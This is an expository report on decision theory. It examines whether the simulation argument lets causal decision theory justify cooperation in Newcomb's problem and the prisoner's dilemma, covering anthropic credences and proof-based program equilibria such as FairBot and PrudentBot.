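# When the partner never simulates you: limits of the simulation argument for causal cooperation

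## Newcomb's problem and the argument that you might be the simulation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what state the world is in. Much of its literature since 1969 concerns cases in which someone else's behaviour is correlated with your choice but not caused by it. For example, a machine may have predicted what you will do, or a twin may be working through the same decision in another room. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should judge an act by what it would cause, and under evidential decision theory (EDT), by what you should expect given that you perform it. The two theories nearly always lead to the same choice in ordinary life. With a predictor or a twin they can lead to different choices, and the causal reasoner then turns down cooperation that would have led to a good outcome.

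The simulation argument for cooperation is a way of avoiding that result without giving up CDT. A predictor might work by running a copy of you and watching what the copy does. If so, you cannot rule out that you are the copy, and the copy's act does cause the prediction. (Nick Bostrom's better-known argument, that we may all be living in a computer simulation, is a separate matter.)

### Two problems in which the views part

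The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You see two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record examined you and predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would one-box, it put the million in the opaque box; otherwise it left the box empty. The contents are already fixed, and your choice now cannot change them.

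Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice you make. Given that you one-box, you should expect R × $1,000,000. Given that you two-box, you should expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. With R at 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so an evidential reasoner one-boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff for any R above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip. This assumes that nothing you know about yourself changes your confidence in the prediction. If you know that the predictor asked a single question, and how people who gave the same answer as you tend to choose, you can already guess what is in the box, and your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

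The causal reasoner starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or already absent. Let p be the probability that it is there. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, so the causal reasoner doesn't need to estimate p. An act *dominates* its rival if it does better in every state of the world and has no influence on which state obtains, and CDT always recommends a dominant act. EDT and CDT disagree only about whether to condition the probability of each state on the act. If u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, EDT ranks acts by the sum over states of P(s | a) × u(a, s). CDT ranks them by the sum of P(s) × u(a, s), where the states are ones the act cannot influence.

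In the prisoner's dilemma, you and a partner who also has something to gain each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Defection therefore dominates, so two causal reasoners get 2 each when they could have had 3.

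An evidential reasoner need not follow them. Suppose your partner thinks so much like you that you expect them to cooperate with probability 0.9 if you cooperate and 0.1 if you defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7, and defecting has one of 2.3. The difference between the two probabilities, here 0.8, is the *dependence* of your partner's choice on yours. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperation when the dependence exceeds two thirds. Against a stranger whose choice is independent of yours, an evidential reasoner also defects.

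The philosopher David Lewis thought the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem were the same problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) restates the dilemma using Newcomb's boxes and payoffs. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for doing so, but the partner receives $1 million in an opaque box. Each prisoner's choice therefore determines whether the other gets the million, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

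### You might be the copy

Nozick doesn't specify how the predictor is right so often, and Neal (2006) takes up that question in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Some people's choices depend on small things, such as whether a particular memory surfaces while they are thinking. Neal argues that to predict these people's choices correctly, a predictor would have to measure their brains and simulate their thinking. Whether every reliable predictor must do so is open to dispute, but the argument needs only a predictor that does.

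Suppose that while you wait in an examination room, the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail. It then simulates how you will deliberate, along with the room and the boxes, on a powerful computer that runs faster than real time. If the simulated you decides to take one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. You walk into the real room only after this.

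Neal assumes functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how its states work, not what it is made of. On that view, the simulated deliberation is conscious, and its thoughts are indistinguishable from yours from the inside. Each running occurrence of your reasoning can be called an *instance* of you. One instance is in your body and another is in the predictor's computer, and each remembers arriving and sees two boxes. In his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines a reader who offers to settle whether they are the simulation by pinching themselves. The simulated double pinches itself too, and is just as convinced that it is real.

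You are left with a self-locating belief, a belief about which instance in the world is you. There are two candidates and your evidence favours neither, so the natural credence is one half for each.

What would your act cause? If you are the real instance, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. If you are the simulated instance there is no money in front of you, but your decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. Neal's 2026 paper sets out the payoffs to the real you in the four possible situations:

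| Your act | You are real; the copy one-boxed | You are real; the copy two-boxed | You are the copy; the real you will one-box | You are the copy; the real you will two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates any longer, so the causal reasoner has to weigh the columns. The gain from one-boxing depends only on which instance you are, and what the other instance does makes no difference to it. With credence one half in each, one-boxing has an even chance of bringing in $1,000,000 and an even chance of costing $1,000. Its expected advantage is therefore

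½ × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $499,500.

The predictor's accuracy has dropped out of the sum.

The same steps apply to the prisoner's dilemma if your partner decides by running a copy of you and doing whatever the copy does. Your partner's cooperation raises your payoff by 3 whatever you do, from 0 to 3 if you cooperate or from 2 to 5 if you defect. Your own cooperation lowers your payoff by 2. If your credence that you are the copy is one half, the expected payoff of cooperating is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 higher than that of defecting. This margin is much smaller than in Newcomb's problem, where you could gain a million by giving up a thousand, so almost any credence in being the copy would be enough to favor one-boxing.

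Both calculations assume that the copy wants the real you to have the money. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) says in a footnote that CDT may favour one-boxing if the simulated version would still care about the rewards paid to the real one. If the copy doesn't care, it has nothing at stake, so one-boxing has an expected cost of $500 and the causal reasoner goes back to taking both boxes. Neal's 2006 paper supposes either that the simulated you has sympathy for the real you, or that you meant to give the winnings to charity all along, in which case both instances want the same thing without needing sympathy. Aaronson, replying to a reader, treats the real person's earnings as the goal by assumption, which someone who thinks self-interest covers only one's own instance can reject.

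### Why no cause runs backwards

The simulation argument for one-boxing does not require a present choice to alter a past prediction, though one-boxers are often accused of assuming this. The clearest account of the order of events is in the discussion beneath *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post by a mathematics student. The predictor scans a participant, agent A, and runs a simulation, agent B. B decides, and the predictor bases its prediction on that decision. Then A meets the boxes and decides. B's decision therefore causes the prediction, while A's decision determines whether A leaves with one box or two and has no effect on B or the prediction. The choice seems to influence the past only because neither agent knows whether it is A or B.

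A sceptic in the same discussion held that CDT fails once the real decision is entangled with an earlier simulated one. Neal instead treated A and B as two people making separate decisions, which will probably match if the simulation is good. It is odd not to know which of the two you are, but Neal gave an ordinary example of similar uncertainty. Someone may know from family lore that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and nobody thinks CDT fails for them.

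Each instance therefore influences either the prediction or the real choice, never both. Cooper and colleagues use this point to distinguish the simulation argument from other theories that favour one-boxing on more or less causal grounds. In those theories, you choose something more abstract than a bodily act, roughly the fact that your reasoning produces a certain output, and that fact determines both the prediction and the act. The simulation argument keeps ordinary physical causation and adds only uncertainty about whether you are the simulation or the real chooser.

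In the same simulated version of the problem, an evidential reasoner facing a near-perfect predictor calculates the advantage of one-boxing as close to $999,000, twice the causal reasoner's figure of $499,500. Neal explains that the causal figure is the gain from one instance's decision, and that the total gain is $999,000 if both instances one-box.

A variant in Neal's 2026 paper shows that the instances are separate deciders. The predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, and participants may randomise. The best plan to adopt in advance is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which leaves a small chance of getting the extra $1,000 and yields eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. When you are deciding, you have credence one quarter that you are the real instance and three quarters that you are a simulated one, whose choice affects the prediction only when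 the other two simulations split. The expected loss from two-boxing equals the expected gain at the same probability, 0.99983. If you and your copies had to act as one, randomising could not have done better than always one-boxing.

### Where the argument comes from

Neal's 2006 paper mentions in a footnote that he had written about the idea some twenty years earlier, in a paper that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Aaronson and a blogger using the name Count Iblis found the argument independently and made it public before Neal did, Aaronson in November 2005 and Count Iblis a month later.

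Lewis had come close to this argument in 1979. He described simulation as the predictive process "par excellence" and imagined someone making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament and seeing whether it took the thousand. As Neal points out, it does not seem to have occurred to Lewis that he might be the replica.

Unlike Neal, Aaronson starts from a definition, on which "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. In his example, a person annoyed with the predictor remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in the names, and one-boxes because 27 is odd. Since a choice can depend on any memory, Aaronson calls the task of predicting it "you-complete", meaning that whoever can do it can predict everything else about you too. By his definition, such a predictor contains another you. Aaronson reaches this conclusion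 quickly, largely because his definition supplies what Neal gets from a theory of consciousness and a claim about brains.

Neal also answered one of Nozick's arguments for two-boxing, in which a friend can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both, so you should do what you know they would advise. Neal replies that if you are the simulated instance, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise one-boxing. The second point seems to assume that the friend is as unsure of being simulated as you are. A friend who knows that both of you are real would still recommend both boxes, but you do not know that you have such a friend, so you cannot rely on that advice.

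Taylor (2016) later generalized the idea in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, which models an agent that passes through a series of states without remembering the earlier ones. Newcomb's problem fits the model if, as Taylor explicitly assumes, the predictor runs a copy of the agent. The copy's choice and the real choice are then two states the agent cannot tell apart. Taylor proves that a causal reasoner has no reason to abandon any policy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the start, provided its credence in each state is proportional to how often it expects to be there. Neal's three simulations are an instance of this. However, a causal reasoner may also have no reason to abandon a worse policy.

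The argument also applies to problems quite unlike Newcomb's, such as counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a large sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* sets the prize at $1,000,000 and assumes that the predictor simulates you only on heads. If you hear the request, you are either a real person who has lost the toss or a simulated one whose answer determines whether the real one gets the prize. If you think the two are equally likely, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950 higher than that of refusing.

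In all these versions, the causal reason to cooperate comes from a positive credence that you are an instance somebody else is running. Many partners run no such instance. One of Neal's predictors sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and bets on what members of each category usually do. It can be accurate enough to make an evidential reasoner one-box, but you have no chance of being a sorting rule, and Neal concludes that you should take both boxes. A program that proves a theorem about your source code, or a civilization that has never heard of you, raises the same problem. This leaves open how a causal reasoner should treat partners that run no copy of it.

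## What the argument requires of the partner

The simulation argument gives a causal reasoner some credence that its own act settles what the partner does. For that credence to favour cooperation, four things must hold:

1. The partner's computation contains an instance of you.
2. That instance cannot tell itself apart from the real you.
3. Its act causes the partner's behaviour.
4. It cares about the payoff to the real you.

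Neal stated all four requirements in 2006. Sorting rules, theorem-proving programs, twins and distant civilizations all fail to meet the first. Other partners meet a requirement only in part, or you may be unsure whether they meet it at all. How large these shortfalls or doubts can be before the argument fails depends heavily on the payoffs.

### What counts as a copy of you

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives another reason to think that a reliable predictor must be a simulator. If the predictor could not follow some process inside you, you could let that process make the decision to defeat the prediction. This is a good argument about predictors who stay reliable even when people try to be unpredictable. But most people don't try, and a predictor could do better than chance on them without following their thoughts.

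Even a detailed simulation might not be an instance of you. If functionalism is false, the simulation could be a philosophical zombie, which behaves as you do but has no experience. You know that you have experience, so you would know you are not the zombie. Neal thinks that someone who holds this view should treat the zombie's output like a prediction from categories, and take both boxes.

With programs, the difficulty is instead how to count instances. A predictor could copy a digital agent exactly and run the copy on a faster machine to foresee the agent's choice perfectly. Neal leaves open whether two computers running the same program on the same inputs produce two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, its single decision presumably settles both the prediction and the choice, which strengthens the case for one-boxing.

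The copy's surroundings must also match yours, so Neal's predictor has to seal the examination and deliberation rooms off from the outside world. If a phone call could reach only the real you, you would know you were real once you answered one, and a causal reasoner would then take both boxes.

### What the copy's act does, and what the copy wants

The copy influences the predictor by ordinary causation, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) also points out, and ordinary causes can be unreliable. Neal imagines that the simulation is accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant errs with probability e, the copy's one-boxing raises the chance that the million is in the box from e to 1 − e, a difference of 1 − 2e. The argument still works in Newcomb's problem when the assistant is very careless. If e is 0.3 and your credence that you are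 the copy is one half, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.4 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $199,500.

The standard prisoner's dilemma allows much less error. Your partner's cooperation raises your payoff by 3 and your own lowers it by 2, so you should cooperate only if (1 − 2e) × 3 exceeds 2. If your partner always simulates you but carries out the result wrongly more than one time in six, you have no causal reason to cooperate.

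The requirement that the copy care about the real you is easier to dispute, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the copy decides. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy not to care, because its thoughts are nearly identical to yours and it is never sure that it isn't the real you. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, he says, so if you cared only about yourself, and not about people who closely resemble you, you wouldn't care about your own future self.

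This last argument seems too quick. You could care about your future self because it will remember what you are doing now and carry on your projects, yet not care about the real participant, who will remember nothing of the copy's deliberation. Uncertainty about which instance you are doesn't supply that concern either, since the calculation already counts the chance that you are the real one. The online post concedes that its assumption on this point may be where the theory fails, but adds that a designer would want to build such concern into an agent.

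The copy may need to care only partly about the real agent's payoff. Suppose you are sure the partner simulates you, and the copy values the real agent's payoff at a fraction w of what the real agent does. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better as long as w is above 0.001. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better only if 3w exceeds 2, so the copy must care more than two thirds as much as the real agent does.

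### When you only suspect a simulation

Neal assumes that you know the predictor uses simulation, or have inferred it from accuracy that nothing else could explain. He sets aside the case in which you only suspect it. (He also sets aside the possibility that the whole scenario is simulated and no real boxes exist, which would not change which act is better, since neither would earn anything.) But you will seldom be certain of a partner's method, so it matters how much doubt you can have before the argument fails.

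Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. Before the toss, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing one of $251,000. What a causal reasoner should do depends on its credence that it is the copy, and there are two main rules for setting that credence.

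The rules come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and they erase her memory of the first awakening so that she cannot tell the two apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* say one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing new. *Thirders* say one third, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings follow heads. In general, *thirding* weights a possible world by how many instances of you it contains, and *halfing* does not.

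The 75% predictor creates the same structure. On heads there is one instance, the real you, and on tails there are two. Thirding gives each of the three instances a credence of 1/3, so you are the copy with probability 1/3. Halfing keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it between the two instances there, so you are the copy with probability 1/4. By thirding, the causal advantage of one-boxing is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. The same calculation by halfing gives $249,250. The prize is so large that one-boxing is better under both rules.

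The general case is this report's own calculation, not a published result. Let s be the probability that the partner simulates you once and does whatever the copy does. With probability 1 − s, the partner acts independently of you. The 75% predictor is the case where s = 1/2.

The real you exists either way, and the copy exists with probability s. Thirding sets your credences in proportion to those expected numbers, 1 and s. You are the copy with probability s/(1 + s) and the real agent with probability 1/(1 + s). In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gains 3 if you are the copy and loses 2 if you are real, so a causal reasoner cooperates if

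3 × s/(1 + s) > 2 × 1/(1 + s).

The denominators cancel, which leaves 3s > 2, or s > 2/3. In Newcomb's problem the same step gives 1,000,000 × s > 1,000, or s > 0.001.

Under halfing, your credence is s/2 that you are the copy and 1 − s/2 that you are real. The condition for cooperating becomes 3s/2 > 2 − s, or s > 0.8.

| Rule | Credence that you are the copy | One-box in Newcomb's problem if | Cooperate in the standard prisoner's dilemma if |
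|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | s/(1 + s) | s > 0.001 | s > 2/3 |
| CDT with halfing | s/2 | s > about 0.002 | s > 0.8 |

A causal reasoner who thinks there is a 1% chance that Newcomb's predictor runs simulations should take one box. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoner needs to be fairly confident of being simulated to cooperate, and a 50% chance isn't enough.

When s is between 2/3 and 0.8, a causal halfer defects even though a policy of cooperating has the higher expected payout, which is a reason to prefer thirding here. At s = 0.75, for example, the expected payout of cooperating is 0.75 × 3 − 2 = 0.25 higher than that of defecting, as judged before the situation arises. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls a game additive if your acts affect neither how often you wake nor what you know when you do, and if the effect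 of each act on the total payout does not depend on your other acts. He proved that in additive games a causal thirder always maximizes the expected payout as judged at the outset, and a causal halfer sometimes does not. The standard prisoner's dilemma against this partner is additive, because the copy's cooperation always adds 3 and the real agent's always subtracts 2.

A causal halfer can also treat two partners differently when nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. Suppose one partner always simulates you but does the opposite of what the simulation does 15% of the time, while another simulates you with probability 0.7 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Both cooperate with probability 0.85 if you cooperate and 0.15 if you defect. A causal thirder cooperates with both, but a causal halfer cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

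None of this proves that thirding gives the correct beliefs, and Conitzer warns against that inference. He describes a game in which Beauty wakes three times whatever happens, so her credences are beyond dispute, yet causal reasoning still earns her less in total than she could have had. He then adds a biased coin that changes her payoffs 1% of the time. A Beauty who mistakes the 1% for 99% ends up richer than one who gets it right, but only by luck. A committed halfer can also reply that Beauty, once awake, has no reason to care about what looked best on Sunday. Neal, however, considers the arguments for one third conclusive.

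### Dependence with and without simulation

If the copy always decides as you do, a partner who simulates you with probability s has a dependence of s. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, EDT's threshold is a dependence of 2/3, which here means s = 2/3. A causal thirder has the same threshold, so the two agree at every value of s.

This agreement depends on pairing each decision theory with the right rule for self-locating belief. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with thirding, and EDT with a version of halfing called double halving. An evidential reasoner who uses thirding counts the copy twice, once in its credences and again by treating its own act as evidence of what the copy does. It would cooperate with this partner whenever s exceeded one half. At s = 0.6, cooperating lowers the expected payoff, judged from the outset, by 0.2.

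EDT and CDT assign different expected values to cooperating when some of the dependence between your choice and your partner's doesn't come from simulation. A partner that isn't simulating you may still make a choice correlated with yours, perhaps because you both had the same teachers. If r is the dependence in that case, the total dependence is s + (1 − s) × r. CDT counts only the part that comes from simulation, because your act has no causal effect on the partner otherwise. With s at 0.3 and r at 0.7, the total is 0.79, and an evidential reasoner expects to gain 3 × 0.79 − 2 = 0.37 by cooperating. A causal thirder has a credence of about 0.23 in being the copy and expects to lose about 0.85.

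When s is zero, cooperating has no causal benefit, so CDT recommends defecting. With some payoffs, EDT disagrees even when the dependence is very weak. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, which uses the sums from Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends cooperating if the dependence is above 0.001, while CDT recommends defecting whatever the dependence is. Neal uses the same sums in a story about two embezzlers and sides with CDT.

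In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the same threshold, a dependence of two thirds, applies to partners who run no simulation. If a predictor bets on your record or traits and is equally accurate for cooperators and defectors, its dependence is twice its accuracy minus one, so it must be right more than five times in six. A predictor who is right 75% of the time falls short. A program that reasons about your source code meets the threshold only if its proofs can tie its act to yours tightly enough. For a partner who merely resembles you, the dependence is set by how much your own choice reveals about theirs. For distant civilizations, the question is whether a slight dependence can be enough when there are very many of them. In all these cases, a causal reasoner expects only to lose by cooperating, even if the dependence is close to one, unless it has a reason to cooperate that doesn't require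 a copy.

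## Partners who predict by proof

A partner with a complete description of you may be able to work out what you will do without running you. This is clearest for programs, because a program's source code fixes how it behaves on every input, and another program can read that code and prove theorems about it. Researchers have studied games between such programs since the 1980s. Some of the programs they have designed cooperate with you only if you cooperate with them, and do so without running any instance of you.

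### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs an act. The acts determine the players' payoffs, which here are those of the standard prisoner's dilemma. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could have earned more by submitting a different program, given the other's program.

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If your partner submits CliqueBot, you earn 3 by submitting it too and at most 2 by submitting anything else, because CliqueBot will defect. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot, although mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium when players choose their acts directly.

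CliqueBot is fragile. In *49*, a research podcast episode (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Searching the partner's code for friendly-looking text is no better. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entrants did this, and he thinks the winning program contained such text but defected anyway.

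It would be safer to respond to what the partner's program does. The obvious way is to run it and copy its action, but if both players submit programs that do this, each run starts another and neither finishes.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that prove things about their partner instead of running it. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that the partner's program cooperates with FairBot, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about programs, because numbers can encode programs and their computations. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a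 program with this property *unexploitable*.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out what FairBot does in this case, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect. Most of the wrong guesses came from imagining an endless regress, in which a proof that FairBot cooperates must contain a proof that FairBot finds a proof,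 and so on.

Both FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic", then it proves P.

If you trust Peano arithmetic, you believe "if P has a proof, then P is true" (□P → P) for every P. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this only for the P that it can already prove. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the axioms are consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove that, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

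Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Peano arithmetic can prove both, because they follow directly from the code.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
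3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano arithmetic proves step 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the regress without needing a proof inside a proof inside a proof. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P".

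1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then so does the equivalent statement □Ψ → P. Peano arithmetic can also prove □Ψ, because it can check the proof of Ψ. Combining the two gives a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
3. That is equivalent to Ψ, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves □Ψ, and P follows from step 2.

For two FairBots, Critch and colleagues paraphrase Ψ as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Because this sentence refers to itself, one finite proof is enough where infinitely many seemed necessary.

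The logic doesn't favour cooperation over defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that defects if it proves that its partner defects and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program each prove that the other defects, so both defect, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. To get cooperation, the programmer has to make the program search for a proof of cooperation.

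### PrudentBot and limits on proof length

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the partner cooperates with PrudentBot and that the partner defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable too, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

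The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it could not prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other.

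These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's version of FairBot searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. When k is very small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. The limits can differ, and the programs can be written in different languages.

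In 2026, researchers began checking these results by computer in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from that year's ICML machine-learning conference, covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, and an automated AI pipeline reproved 40 of the outcomes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, then removed Critch and colleagues' assumption that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of characters proportional to that proof's length. They proved a weaker bound for one particular system and showed that it is enough. The cooperation of two length-limited FairBots is now a machine-checked theorem that no longer rests on this assumption. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

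The theorem does not give the value of k at which cooperation begins. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists as an open problem the closely related question of how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion must be than the proof of its hypothesis. PrudentBot is even harder to analyse with proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues show that two PrudentBots with the same limit k cooperate only if their proof system can prove, in about k characters, that no contradiction has a proof of about k characters, and nobody knows whether it can.

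### A partner that runs you and copies you

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) returns to running the partner and adds a way for the runs to stop. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the partner's program, with its own source code as input, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but at every level there is a probability ε that the chain ends. With ε at 0.05, the chain averages 20 programs, counting the outermost. The innermost program cooperates and each of the others copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

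Call this program the grounded FairBot, and suppose that you submit a program that cooperates with it with probability p. It cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Since its cooperation is worth 3 to you and your own costs you 2, your expected payoff is

2 − 2p + 3 × (ε + (1 − ε)p) = 2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 1/3, you do best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.05 you earn 3 by cooperating and 2.15 by defecting.

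With three or more players, the simulations may never finish. A program that runs two others, each with probability 1 − ε, starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, so the runs multiply if ε is less than one half. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so the depth counts down to zero. These programs can sustain in equilibrium any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Without a shared list, simulating programs can't sustain every such outcome.

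Now suppose that your own program isn't a fixed rule but a causal reasoner that weighs up the two acts, and that your partner is the grounded FairBot. All four requirements of the simulation argument can hold:

- When your partner runs your code, the run is an instance of you.
- The instance receives the same input as the real you, so it can't tell that it is simulated.
- Your partner copies the instance's act, so the act causes your partner's behaviour.
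- Whether the instance cares about the real you depends on how your designer wrote the goal. If the goal is the payoff of the program the designer submitted, both instances share it. If it is whatever reward reaches the machine the code is running on, the simulated instance has nothing at stake.

Your partner runs you with probability 1 − ε, so the earlier analysis of a partner who may or may not simulate you applies, with s = 1 − ε. A causal thirder cooperates if ε is below 1/3, and a causal halfer cooperates if ε is below 1/5. The thirder's threshold is the same as the threshold for choosing which program to submit, so a causal thirder who is already running does what its designer would have wanted.

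### Why a proof search contains no instance of you

FairBot can produce the same outcome as the grounded FairBot, and the two cooperate with each other, but FairBot doesn't simulate anyone. In the version Critch and colleagues describe, it goes through strings of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof that you cooperate. If the proof it finds uses Löb's theorem, that proof relies on very little about you, mainly that your code makes you cooperate if you find a certain proof. Neither the search nor the check reproduces the steps of your deliberation.

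When two FairBots meet, the proofs they find cannot both be step-by-step records of each other's runs. A complete record of FairBot 2's run would include its check of the proof it found, so the record would be longer than that proof. The same holds for FairBot 1, so each proof would have to be longer than the other. The students and faculty who expected a regress were right that two programs can't both finish by following each other step by step, but they overlooked that a proof can establish what a program does without following it.

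FairBot therefore fails the first requirement of the simulation argument, so the other three don't apply. Aaronson's looser definition of you, as whatever suffices to predict your behaviour, doesn't help the argument, because FairBot can prove that you will cooperate without being able to predict what you would do in any other situation.

Some proofs are hard to distinguish from simulations. Suppose your program deliberates for a million steps and then cooperates. One valid proof of this lists the program's state after each step and ends with "cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues observe that a successful simulation is itself a computational proof of what the simulated program does, so such a record lies somewhere between proof and simulation.

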